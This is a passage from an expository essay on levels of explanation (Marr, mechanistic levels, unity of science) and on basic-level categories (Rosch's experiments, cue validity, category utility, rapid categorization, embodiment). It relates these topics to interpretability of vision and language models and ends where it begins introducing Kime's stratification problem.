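# Concepts and neural mechanisms: levels of explanation and what they mean for interpretability

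## Concepts, neural activity and the senses of "level"

A concept-level description describes behaviour or processing using categories that people use, such as "it recognised a dog". A neural description of the same event lists the firing of nerve cells in a brain, or the values of the units in an artificial neural network as it runs. Psychologists have mostly worked with concepts and neuroscientists with cells, while researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use both vocabularies for the systems they build. Philosophers of science have long asked how the two kinds of description are related. An answer would ground the concept-level description, which means showing which neural states and processes make it true, and how.

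Suppose a person and a vision model, a network trained to label photographs, receive the same picture of a poodle on a lawn. The person says "dog", and the model gives its highest score to the label "dog". We can say that each recognised a dog. We can also describe the neural activity in each as a very long list, without referring to dogs. "Dog" is a basic-level category here, which means it belongs to the middle level of a taxonomy, where people most readily name and sort things. "Animal" is superordinate to it and "poodle" is subordinate.

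"Level" has several meanings, and the concept "dog" is at a higher level than a neuron in only some of them, though most people would simply say it is higher. A level of explanation is a family of explanations that share a vocabulary and a degree of detail. The stratification problem is how to relate two such levels without merging them or cutting them off from each other. It is hard to state this problem before settling which sense of "level" is meant.

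### Units, layers and population codes

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its smallest working part, the unit, takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. In a vision model, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, each later layer receives the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces one score per label. A training procedure compares the scores with the correct labels over many pictures and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error, so the model can learn to recognize dogs without anyone writing a rule for them. A language model works on the same principle, with pieces of text in place of pixels.

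A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers the layer holds for one input. If the layer has a thousand units, the vector is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Experimenters can describe brain activity similarly, by counting the electrical pulses that each neuron in a group sends in a short interval and listing the counts. "Neural activity" covers both cases, although a living cell is far more complicated than a weighted sum.

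Information about a category may be contained in the list of activations as a whole but not in any single entry. For example, two units might respond to two dog pictures with activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), and to two cat pictures with (1, 2) and (3, 4). No cut-off on either unit alone separates dogs from cats, because the first unit's values are 2 and 4 for dogs and 1 and 3 for cats, and the second unit's are the reverse. But the first activation minus the second is +1 for every dog picture and −1 for every cat picture. This is a population code, in which many units jointly carry information that no single unit carries. The subtraction also defines a direction in activation space. Researchers call a direction, or another component of the space, a feature when they propose it as a unit of what the network represents.

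*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists moved from studying single cells to studying population codes. Early investigators found neurons that responded to an oriented bar or to a face, and proposed that such cells explained how the brain represents objects. Later researchers studied the information that many cells carry together, and then how their joint activity changes over time. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, experimenters could still decode the details of an animal's task after excluding every individually selective neuron. Research on vision models followed a similar sequence. Investigators found units that seemed to detect objects, and then found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. Other experiments found interpretable units that changed a model's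 output when manipulated, so the single unit is sometimes the right thing to study. These mixed results support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the choice between units, features and larger structures is a hypothesis to test for each phenomenon.

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defines its mechanistic branch as the search for the features, circuits and learned algorithms that give rise to a trained network's behaviour. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a task together. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned set. These features are often easier to interpret than units, but autoencoders trained separately on the same activity can yield different individual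 features, so a "dog" feature from one may have no exact counterpart in another.

### Five claims that are easy to run together

Suppose that a researcher announces that certain neurons, or certain units, "represent dogs". The sentence could mean any of the following.

1. The activity correlates with the concept: these units are, on average, more active when the picture shows a dog.
2. The activity lets an observer decode the concept: from this layer's activation vector, a researcher can tell dog pictures from the others.
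3. The system's behaviour causally depends on the activity: suppress it, and the model no longer labels poodles "dog".
4. The activity realises the concept-level state: for this model, being in this pattern is what recognising a dog consists in.
5. The activity explains the behaviour: the model said "dog" because these units combined evidence of a muzzle, fur and ears in a specified way.

A unit can correlate with a concept without reliably distinguishing it from others. In the toy example, the first unit averages 3 for dogs and 2 for cats, so it correlates with "dog", but it still cannot sort the pictures. Decoding is a stricter test. Information is decodable if an observer can read it from the activity, and it is used if the system's own later processing depends on it. Decodable information is not always used. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which the category of an object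 was decodable across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it. This prediction is still a correlation, so even the regions that predicted people's answers may only reflect a decision made elsewhere. Hu and colleagues find the same gap in language models, some of which encode grammatical properties that their training task never required.

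To establish use, experimenters intervene by silencing neurons or setting activations to zero, then observe what changes. But a change in behaviour may reflect how the rest of the system reacts as much as what the damaged part did. When researchers abruptly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. Permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The results differ because sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. Language models show a milder version of the problem. If a researcher removes an attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another, later components partly compensate, and by different amounts for different inputs. Blacking out the pixels of the photograph will also change the label, so causal dependence alone doesn't show that a part recognises anything.

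On most accounts of causation, realisation is not a causal relation. For soup to be at a certain temperature just is, or at least consists in, its molecules having a certain average kinetic energy, so the motion of the molecules does not cause the heat. Craver's *Levels* (2015) illustrates the mistake with an old cookbook, which apparently told readers that a microwave oven excites the molecules in soup and that these heat the soup by rubbing together. A realised state occurs at the same time as the state that realises it, whereas a cause normally precedes its effect. The realised state also cannot change without some change in what realises it, although different lower-level states can realise the same higher-level state. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and the person and the vision model are an instance of it if both really do recognise a dog.

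It may therefore be confused to ask whether a pattern of activity caused the model to recognise the dog. If "recognising" means the whole process from pixels to label, the pattern is part of that process and did not cause it. If it means the label produced at the end, the pattern may well be one of the causes. Craver says this same ambiguity between a process and its product is why it sounds natural to say that spark plugs cause an engine to run.

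Explanation requires more than evidence of a causal effect. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies find a component with a causal effect but don't explain what it does. They point to work that traced a language model's factual knowledge to certain middle layers. Later researchers found that knowing where a fact seemed to be stored did not tell them where an edit would successfully change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the related point that a finding can be correct but incomplete. The finding that one component retrieves facts about Paris, for example, may correctly describe one causal pathway and leave out all the others. Interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, so there is no agreed standard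 of proof for the fifth claim.

### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels in cognitive science comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) introduced it with a supermarket cash register, which can be explained at three levels. The level of computational theory covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition is the operation that meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The level of hardware implementation covers the physical device that carries out the procedure.

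Each level only loosely constrains the next. Decimal, binary and Roman numerals can all be used for addition, and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register. Two of Marr's contemporaries built a machine from wooden construction toys that played noughts and crosses using a standard unbeatable algorithm. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper (Marr, 1976), had four levels and described them as "nearly independent". By 1982 Marr had three levels, "coupled, but only loosely", and accepted that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb, for example, is explained mainly by the physical mechanisms of the eye and brain.

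In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that the computational level explains why a system does what it does, as well as stating what it does. Readers often overlook the "why". Their example is a group of brainstem cells that receives signals about how fast the eye is moving and must send out signals about where the eye is. The eye's position is the integral of its velocity over time, and the cells compute an integral because they have to match that relation. A description of the cells alone would not give this reason, because part of it is a fact about the eye's movement, outside the brain. The algorithmic level contributes separately by capturing patterns of organisation that give the same result in different materials. For example, two elements that inhibit each other can form a switch, whatever they are made of.

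All three levels describe the same system, not progressively smaller parts of it. Bechtel and Shagrir call them levels of analysis, as opposed to levels of organisation. Craver calls them levels of realisation, because the hardware realises the algorithm, which in the right setting realises the computation.

### Marr's levels applied to language models

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses grammar to illustrate the levels. At the computational level, the claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that the model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb form. At the implementation level, the claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for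 the others. For example, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would also complete most sentences correctly, but would fail on "the keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural.

An explanation at the computational level can predict specific errors as well as name an ability. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction that follows from the training objective alone. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in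 writing. The model is long out of date, but this form of explanation still applies. It derives a specific pattern of error from what training rewarded, without examining the network's internals. Ku and colleagues add that departures from an ideal solution show where an explanation at another level is needed.

The boundary of a network's implementation level is less settled than these examples suggest. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons, circuits and population activity at that level. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a different use of the scheme, in which the network's architecture and learning procedure belong to the algorithmic level, and implementation means the software and graphics processors that run it. Both uses are defensible, because units do for a network roughly what neurons do for a brain, but a unit is also a piece of arithmetic that can run on any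 suitable chip. Vilas and colleagues also distinguish levels of abstraction within the implementation level, so the same network can be described by its neurons, its circuits or its directions in activation space. Someone who grounds "dog" in an activation vector has reached the implementation level under the first convention, but has connected two descriptions of a program under the second.

The scheme also allows a concept to explain behaviour when nothing inside the system corresponds to it neatly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that explanations in terms of symbols and rules can be right at the computational level even if the underlying algorithm uses neither, because engineers train networks to approximate symbolic systems such as language, computer code and mathematics. By the same reasoning, people's use of the label "dog" for training pictures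 helps to explain why a vision model sorts photographs as it does. This explanation is real and easy to give, but it does not show whether the model classified a photograph of a poodle using anything internal that corresponds to the concept "dog".

### Parts, sciences and grain

Marr's scheme redescribes a whole system, while Craver's levels of mechanism relate a whole to its parts. A mechanism here is a set of parts that interact in an organised way and so do something together that none of them does alone. One activity is at a lower mechanistic level than another if and only if it is a component of the other, and a component must contribute to what the whole does. Craver's standard example is a rat learning its way through a maze. The hippocampus, a brain region, contributes by forming a map of the maze. Changes in the strength of connections between its cells contribute to the map, and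 the opening of certain receptor molecules contributes to those changes.

Such levels are local to the mechanism for a given activity, and an investigator has to discover how many there are. The kidney's filtering units, for instance, are neither above nor below the hippocampus, since neither is a part of the other. A particular cell is below a particular hippocampus if it contributes to what that hippocampus is doing, but this does not mean that cells in general are below organs in general.

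Oppenheim and Putnam sought that general ordering in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). They listed six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything on a level above the lowest had to decompose into things on the level below, and each level had its own branch of science. Roughly, one branch reduces another if its theories explain all the observations that the other's theories explain and are at least as well systematised. The reduction is a micro-reduction when the reducing branch's objects are parts of the other's objects. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it reasonable to suppose that the behaviour of individual neurons might one day explain the laws of psychology, that biochemistry might explain the neurons, and so on down. They did not expect anyone to derive human behaviour directly from atomic physics.

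They also saw that such a reduction can easily become empty. If we define "Tran" as the property of being an atom of a transparent substance, we can "explain" why water is transparent by saying that all its atoms are Tran. To prevent this, they restricted each level to a list of predicates already in use there. The same problem arises in networks when a researcher names a unit "the dog unit" because it responds to dogs, then explains the model's recognition of a dog by that unit's activity. This explanation is empty until the researcher can describe the unit without using the term to be explained.

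The last sense of "level" is grain, or abstraction. One description is higher than another if it leaves out more detail, so "animal" is higher than "dog", and "dog" is higher than "poodle". Grain is a property of descriptions, not of the things they describe, so anything, large or small, can be described in more or less detail.

### Is "dog" above a neuron?

| Sense of "level" | What puts one item above another | Where "dog" stands |
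|---|---|---|
| Marr's levels | The lower description says how the system does what the higher one specifies | The task of telling dogs from other things is above the circuitry that performs it |
| Levels of mechanism | The lower activity is a working part of the higher one | Recognising a dog is above the firing of those neurons that contribute to it, and of no others |
| Levels of science | The objects of the lower science are parts of the objects of the higher one | Above, for a person: psychology studies organisms, and organisms consist of cells |
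| Grain | The higher description omits more detail | It depends on which two descriptions one compares |

The agreement in the upper rows is partly an accident of wording. In a mechanism, neurons are parts of an activity, such as someone's recognising a dog, and not parts of the category "dog". So anyone who says that the concept is at a higher mechanistic level than the cells must mean a particular person's activity of applying the concept on a particular occasion.

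The artificial network is the hardest case for Oppenheim and Putnam's scheme. They mention in passing that a telephone booth belongs to the level of molecules. A computer presumably belongs there too, as do the circuits that store its activations, so the vision model and its units would share a level. Marr's levels and Craver's avoid this problem because neither depends on what a thing is made of.

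Grain orders descriptions differently from the other senses of "level". The average activity of a whole brain region is a coarser description than the firing of one cell, but it is no closer to the concept "dog". "A wet black poodle with a red collar" is a very fine description, but it is still at the concept level. Grain is also the only sense that orders "animal", "dog" and "poodle". Recognising a poodle is not a component of recognising an animal, and the psychology of poodle recognition is not a lower-level science than the psychology of animal recognition. The "basic level" in psychology is a position in a taxonomy, so the word "level" does not imply that "animal" is further from the neurons than "poodle" is.

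### Do levels exist at all?

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from mismatches like these. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik argues that composition, size, speed, mechanism, realisation and abstraction give different orderings that overlap only haphazardly. A sodium ion may be part of an elephant or part of a glass of salt water, so its place among parts and wholes depends on where it is. The solder in an old water pipe deforms very slowly at a very small scale, but the resulting failure of the whole water system is large and sudden. In her view, each of these relations produces separate nested hierarchies, and there is no way to match the layers of one hierarchy to those of another.

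In *Patterns in cognitive phenomena and pluralism of explanatory styles*, Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira extend the argument to the study of the mind. They consider research on criminal behaviour, which variously cites brain activity, personality, perception and poverty. Even if poverty affects brain chemistry, the chemistry is not part of poverty and does not realise it. The factors are mostly causes and effects of one another, and the explanations differ in style and pick out cross-cutting patterns. They make a similar point about cognitive traits, arguing that nobody has shown that neural patterns implement these traits in the way people assume when they talk of levels.

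Defenders of levels have conceded a good deal in response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) records their objections that critics target Oppenheim and Putnam's layer cake, which has few advocates left, and that biologists use the notion of levels in restricted settings or as a rough guide to inquiry. Craver never meant his levels to span nature. Potochnik replies that once levels are this local, the relation of part to whole is sufficient, and the word "level" adds only a temptation to overgeneralise. Some mechanists now partly agree with her. On the "flat" view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a mechanistic level is just a cluster of interacting units within one causal network.

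The local reply seems to be enough for the question about dogs. To ground "it recognised a dog", one needs to know whether this activity, in this brain or this network, realises the recognising, not how the whole universe divides into layers. Little is lost if someone prefers to drop the word "level" and speak of parts and realisers. However, local levels do not by themselves support comparisons between systems. "One step up from the units" in a vision model and "one step up from the cells" in visual cortex are positions in two separate hierarchies, so any claim that they correspond has to rest on evidence about those two systems.

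The local reply does not answer one of Potochnik's examples, in which a fish, its surroundings and its predators' eyes together realise its camouflage. Recognising a dog may be similar. Whether a pattern of activation picks out dogs, or only the lawns on which people tend to photograph them, may depend on the training pictures and on what there is to recognise in the environment. An investigator who studies only the units could then observe most of the realiser and still be unable to say what it realises.

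## Basic-level categories and how they are measured

Most people who are shown a poodle say "dog", although it is also an animal and a pet. This may be only a habit of speech, in which case there is little reason to expect anything in a brain or a network to correspond to it. But if it follows from how properties cluster in the world, any system that learns from the same world might make the same division. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s and have proposed several measures of what makes a category basic.

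### The experiments of Rosch and colleagues

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues argued against the view that languages divide a continuous world arbitrarily. Attributes do not occur independently. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. Rosch and colleagues predicted that one level of each taxonomy would match these clusters of attributes best, and they ran twelve experiments to find it. Many of the experiments used nine taxonomies of common nouns, one of which included "clothing", "shirt" and "dress shirt".

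In the first experiment, 200 students listed attributes for 90 object names, with 20 students assigned to each name. An attribute counted if at least six of the 20 listed it. "Clothing" had few such attributes, "shirt" had many, and "dress shirt" had only a few more than "shirt". Seven judges then checked and corrected the lists, which left the members of "furniture" with no attributes in common.

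In the second experiment, 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using each object. A movement counted as shared if at least four people described the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the sequence. There is no standard way to use clothing in general, but there is a standard way to put on a sock, and it is nearly the same for long and short socks.

The next two experiments relied on shape. Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of 64 pictured objects, four of each of 16 kinds, and scaled them to a common size. They overlaid pairs of outlines and divided the area they shared by the area they did not. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects of the same basic category overlapped more than objects that shared only a superordinate category. Objects of the same subordinate category overlapped more still, but the increase was much smaller. The researchers also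 drew the average of two outlines and asked students to identify it. Students named 78% of the averages correctly when both outlines came from one basic category. When the outlines shared only a superordinate category, such as furniture, students identified that category no better than chance unless they could still recognize one of the original objects.

Later experiments measured how people respond to pictures. In one, students heard a name and then had to find a partly hidden picture on one side of a card. In another, 45 students heard a name half a second before a photograph appeared and pressed a key to say whether the name was true of it. In a third, students wrote down the name of each pictured object. Some saw a set in which "clothing" would have distinguished the shirt from everything else, but they still wrote "shirt". A separate test confirmed that they knew the other names, and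 the superordinate word was more frequent in English in nine of 15 comparisons.

| Measure | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes listed in common, for clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Movements described in common, for clothing | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Hidden pictures found after hearing the name | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| Average time to confirm a true name | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |
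| Names written for pictures | 1 | 1,595 | 14 |

In the first three rows of the table, the figures jump between the superordinate and the basic level, then change little at the subordinate level. In the last two rows, the basic level does better than the levels on both sides. The jump is a reason not to use a more general category than "shirt", but not a reason to avoid a more specific one. Rosch and colleagues explained the preference for the basic level as a balance between learning as much as possible about a category's members and ignoring differences that don't matter for the purpose at hand.

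Children showed the same preference. Three-year-olds had to pick the two pictures out of three that were "the same kind of thing", so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 99% of the time when the pair came from one basic category, such as two cats, but only 55% of the time when it came from one superordinate category, such as a cat and a dog.

For these students, the more general categories "tree", "fish" and "bird" were basic. The researchers had expected "maple", "trout" and "eagle" to be basic, based on anthropologists' work on plant names. Basic categories therefore have no fixed rank in biology. "Bird" covers thousands of species, while "dog" covers one.

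### Cue validity

Rosch and colleagues proposed that basic categories have the highest cue validity. The cue validity of a feature f for a category c is P(c | f), the probability that a thing belongs to the category given that it has the feature.

A small invented world with eight equally common kinds of thing shows the difficulty: two breeds of dog, two kinds of bird, two of car and two of boat. It has 22 features, each of which a kind either has or lacks. Each superordinate category (animals and vehicles) has one feature of its own, each of the four basic categories has three, and each of the eight subordinate kinds has one. For example, all animals breathe, all dogs bark and only poodles have curly coats. If something barks, it is certainly a dog and therefore certainly an animal. If it breathes, it is certainly an animal, but the chance that it is a dog is only one half. So "dog" never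 has a higher cue validity than "animal", and sometimes has a lower one. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, give the general reason, which they credit to an earlier paper by Murphy. A thing can't be more likely to belong to a category than to a larger category that contains it.

Rosch and colleagues had seen this objection. They defined the cue validity of a whole category as the sum of the cue validities of its attributes, and noted in a footnote that this sum is not a probability. In the invented world, adding up only the features that every member of the category has gives scores of 1 for "animal", 3.5 for "dog" and 2.75 for "poodle", so the middle level scores highest. Adding up every feature that any member has gives 11 for "animal", 5.5 for "dog" and 2.75 for "poodle". The middle level's advantage therefore depends on the restriction to shared features, which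 brings in a second quantity, P(f | c), the chance that a member of the category has the feature. Psychologists call this category validity. Used alone, it has the opposite fault, because it tends to be highest for the most specific category; a robin, for example, is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

### Category utility

Corter and Gluck derived a better measure from the idea that a category is useful because it helps people predict the features of things and tell others about them. Suppose a person guesses whether an object has some feature, and guesses "yes" as often as the feature occurs. If the feature has probability P(f), the person correctly guesses "yes" with probability P(f)². If the person knows that the object belongs to category c, this becomes P(f | c)². Corter and Gluck multiply the improvement, P(f | c)² − P(f)², by P(c), because it is available only when the object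 belongs to c.

In their example, a third of newspapers are tabloids. Pictures appear on the front page of 90% of tabloids and 60% of all newspapers, so the utility of "tabloid" is 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²), or about 0.15. All newspapers use black ink, so this feature adds nothing to the utility.

That formula scores one category. Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, compared whole levels by averaging the scores of the categories at each level. With K categories at a level, and each feature f_i taking values v (here "yes" and "no"), the average is

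CU = (1/K) Σ_k P(c_k) Σ_i Σ_v [P(f_i = v | c_k)² − P(f_i = v)²]

The inner sums give the expected gain in correct guesses. In the invented world, a person who knows nothing about an object can expect to guess 14.75 of its 22 features correctly. Someone who knows it is a dog is sure of 20 features and has an even chance of guessing each of the two that separate the breeds, so they can expect to guess 21 correctly.

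| What the person knows | Number of categories (K) | Expected correct guesses | Gain | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate category | 2 | 17.5 | 2.75 | 1.375 |
| Basic category | 4 | 21 | 6.25 | 1.5625 |
| Subordinate category | 8 | 22 | 7.25 | 0.906 |

The basic level scores highest, although the total gain is largest for the subordinate level. A finer division can never reduce the total gain, so the basic level scores highest only because the formula divides by K. This effectively penalizes having many small categories, each of which seldom applies.

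Which level scores highest depends on how many features each category has. If each superordinate category has three features of its own and each basic category has one, the scores become 1.875, 1.3125 and 0.78, and "animal" scores higher than "dog". For the finest level to score highest, with the other features as they were originally, each of the eight kinds would need at least 23 features of its own.

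The psychologists Hoffmann and Ziessler had already run a similar experiment with people, teaching each participant one of three artificial taxonomies that differed in how the members of each category shared features. Participants responded fastest at the top level in one taxonomy, the middle level in another and the bottom level in the third. Gluck and Corter found that average category utility predicted the order of the reaction times in all three, apart from one tie. Cue validity was highest for the top level in all three, and category validity did not distinguish between the levels.

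Participants in such experiments learn all the categories in the laboratory, so word frequency and childhood learning cannot explain the result. Corter and Gluck conclude that basic-level words are short, common and learned early because the categories are useful, not the other way round. The experiments show that the arrangement of features is enough to produce the effect, but they do not rule out that a short, familiar word also makes a category easier to use outside the laboratory.

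*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on the measure by replacing its guessing score with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the category reduces uncertainty about the features. Both versions are explanations at Marr's computational level because they give a reason for having a category such as "dog" but no procedure for recognising a dog. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch likewise did not offer her principles as a model of how minds process categories.

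### Experts, penguins and very brief displays

One participant in the 1976 experiments, a former airplane mechanic, listed many more attributes for airplanes than the handful most students gave. He also described different movements for different engines and pictured the planes from below. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) studied such expertise systematically and found that, within their own field, experts used subordinate names as often as basic ones and applied them as quickly.

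Corter and Gluck's formula for a single category correctly predicts the direction of this shift. If someone in the invented world learns five distinguishing features for each breed of dog, but still knows only one for each of the other kinds, the utility of "dog" falls from 1.5625 to 1.0, because the word now leaves ten features open, and the utility of "poodle" rises to 1.125. Utility also depends on which things are being considered. At a dog show, where everything on display is a dog, "dog" has a utility of zero, and even one feature per breed makes the breeds worth naming. Whether a category is basic therefore depends on what a person knows and which things they are choosing among.

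Some members of a category are exceptions for everyone. People identify a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird, presumably because it looks so unlike other birds. Psychologists call the level at which people first identify an object its entry level, and for a penguin this is the subordinate level.

Experiments with very brief displays posed a more serious challenge. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, showed photographs for 26 milliseconds and told participants to release a button if they saw a target. Participants took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer when the target was "dog" or "bird" than when it was "animal". Rosch and colleagues had found the opposite order for basic and superordinate names.

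In the main experiments, people took longer for "dog" than for "animal" partly because half of the pictures they had to ignore in the dog task showed other animals. When Macé and colleagues removed these, participants were as fast for "dog" as for "animal". The extra time seems to come from telling dogs from other animals, not from a fixed delay in using a more specific category.

This cannot be the full explanation, because Rosch and colleagues also used easy alternatives. Their false names always came from a different superordinate category, so a student who heard "chair" could have answered correctly after seeing only that the object was furniture. Students were still fastest at the basic level. The tasks also differed in that Rosch's students had to connect each picture with a new word, whereas participants in the later experiments looked for the same target in block after block of pictures.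 Macé and colleagues suspect that linking an image to its name takes up much of the time in the older tasks. Macaque monkeys, which don't name objects, can do the rapid animal task nearly as accurately as people and considerably faster.

Vanmarcke, Calders and Wagemans (2016), in *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization*, measured accuracy instead of speed. They showed each picture for 16 to 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled image to interrupt processing, and people were consistently more accurate at the superordinate level. But Vanmarcke and colleagues report earlier work in which this advantage disappeared when the target category changed every few trials. Preparation evidently contributes to the advantage, since people who know they will be looking for animals can tune their attention to whatever separates animals from other things.

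In *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies*, Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017) offer a reason based on the images themselves. They flashed pictures for 12.5 milliseconds, some of them filtered to keep only coarse patterns of light and dark. People could still tell animals from cars in the coarse pictures, but they needed finer detail to tell birds from other animals, and ducks from pigeons. Two computer models showed a similar pattern of accuracy, so the explanation may not depend on anything specific to the brain. However, the experiment varied the category level and the similarity of the alternatives together, since a duck resembles a pigeon far more than it resembles a car, and either could account for the result.

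### One basic level or several?

"The basic level" has come to refer to at least three things: the level at which features cluster, the level at which people name things, and the level at which they can first tell things apart. The first two are the same when a non-expert has time to look at a chair, which is why one term seemed enough. They differ for penguins and for experts, and the third differs from both when displays are very brief.

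We can reasonably treat these as several phenomena with a partly shared cause. The clustering of features makes some categories more useful than others, and the names people use tend to reflect this. Clustering also affects the speed of a judgement, as do the alternatives, the time available and what the person is prepared for. Simulated networks that learn by small adjustments can produce both the early advantage of "animal" and the later advantage of "dog", so the two findings are compatible. Together, the findings rule out the view that the mind always reaches "dog" first and then works out "animal" from it. Researchers looking for the basic level in neural activity therefore have to specify which of these phenomena the activity should explain.

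### Does "dog" depend on having a body?

The linguist George Lakoff interpreted these findings more ambitiously. Lakoff and Johnson (1999), in *The Embodied Mind*, describe the basic level by four conditions. It is the highest level at which a single mental image can represent the whole category, members have a similar overall shape, and people use similar movements to interact with them. It is also where we organise most of our knowledge. We can picture a chair, recognise its shape and sit on it, but we have no mental image of furniture in general and no common way of interacting with it.

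Lakoff and Johnson conclude that the basic level comes from the body. They explain the conditions with a proposal from Tversky and Hemenway's *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, which traced the basic level to the parts of objects. A chair's legs, seat and back determine how it looks and how one sits on it. Lakoff and Johnson infer from this that basic-level concepts are neural structures that belong to, or make use of, the brain's systems for perception and movement. They also infer that the world does not come divided into categories independently of creatures like us.

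The experiments cannot show that movement is what makes a category basic, because movements, shapes and attributes all change at roughly the same level. Rosch and colleagues saw little point in asking which of these factors comes first. "Bird" behaved as a basic category even though students described only seven shared movements for birds, compared with 19 for items of clothing. The formula for category utility also has no term for the body.

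But a perceiver's body helps determine which features there are to count. Rosch and colleagues remark that a dog's world must include attributes of smell that people cannot perceive. They also hold that people can ignore or exaggerate, but not create, correlations among the attributes they perceive, which leaves much of the structure in the world.

Vervaeke and Green (1997) had criticized an earlier version of the theory, from Lakoff's 1987 book *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things*. They object that Lakoff never says what form a basic-level concept takes. If it resembles a picture, it has the well-known problems of treating pictures as thoughts, and if it resembles a sentence, the theory returns to the view it was meant to replace. Lakoff calls the underlying structure "preconceptual" and says it arises from regular correlations in bodily experience. Vervaeke and Green reply that a correlation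 does not represent anything until something interprets it. Another of their objections is that the theory leads to a regress. Lakoff holds that people understand the world through simplified mental models, but many models could fit any situation, so some further mechanism has to choose among them, and that mechanism would then be the important part of the explanation.

Lakoff (2012), in *Explaining Embodied Cognition Results*, partly answers the question of form. He proposes that concepts are circuits connected to the body, and that people imagine an action with much of the circuitry they use to perform it. Such a circuit would give researchers something definite to look for, but they would still need to explain what makes its activity represent dogs rather than just usually accompany seeing or stroking one.

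### Naming by models without bodies

Vision-language models, which take an image and produce text, provide a limited test because they have never handled objects or gone through childhood. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, on 28,250 photographs from a collection with 565 everyday categories. The prompt asked for the main subject "in minimal words", and a response counted as basic if it contained the category's name. Llama used the basic level for 60% of the pictures and Molmo for 52%. Both did so slightly more often for living things than for other objects. When the prompt told the models to answer as an expert on whatever the picture showed, the figures fell to 54% and 49%.

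Sawyer and colleagues regard anything above 50% as a sign of the human preference, because the basic name is the one people use most. This threshold is doubtful because the most common of three levels can account for well under half of the answers, and the students in 1976 chose basic names almost 99% of the time. Matching words is also a crude way to detect a level. "A poodle dog" would count as basic because it contains "dog", while calling the dog a sheep would count as avoiding the basic level, even though "sheep" is also a basic name. With the expert prompt, statements of expertise took up part of the 30-token limit, so some answers may have ended before they named the object. The fall of three to six points under that prompt is therefore weak evidence that models shift as human experts do.

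However, the models often use basic-level names even though they have no bodies. This is evidence against the claim that a system needs movement and touch to acquire the naming preference. It does not refute Lakoff's account of people, because the models learned from text and captions written by people with bodies. They could have acquired the preference from this data without the bodily experience that, on his account, produced it in people.

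These results are also weak evidence about what happens inside the models. One network might distinguish dozens of breeds and combine them only when it selects a word, while another might separate dogs from other things early on and carry no information about breed. Both would call the poodle "dog", so counting their answers to that question could not tell them apart. A change of wording under an expert prompt would not show that the internal categories had changed either, because an instruction can change which word the model chooses without changing the distinctions its image-processing layers make.

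## The stratification problem: levels both linked and separate

If the names that people and models give to pictures do not reveal the categories they use internally, researchers could try to match neural activity to those categories instead. Kime (1996), in *Semantics and the Stratification of Explanation in Cognitive Science*, argued that any such attempt faces a dilemma. This little-known University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis is dated 1996 on its title page, but the Edinburgh Research Archive lists it under 1998 and put it online only in 2018. "Stratification" is Kime's own term and never became standard, but the difficulty is general.

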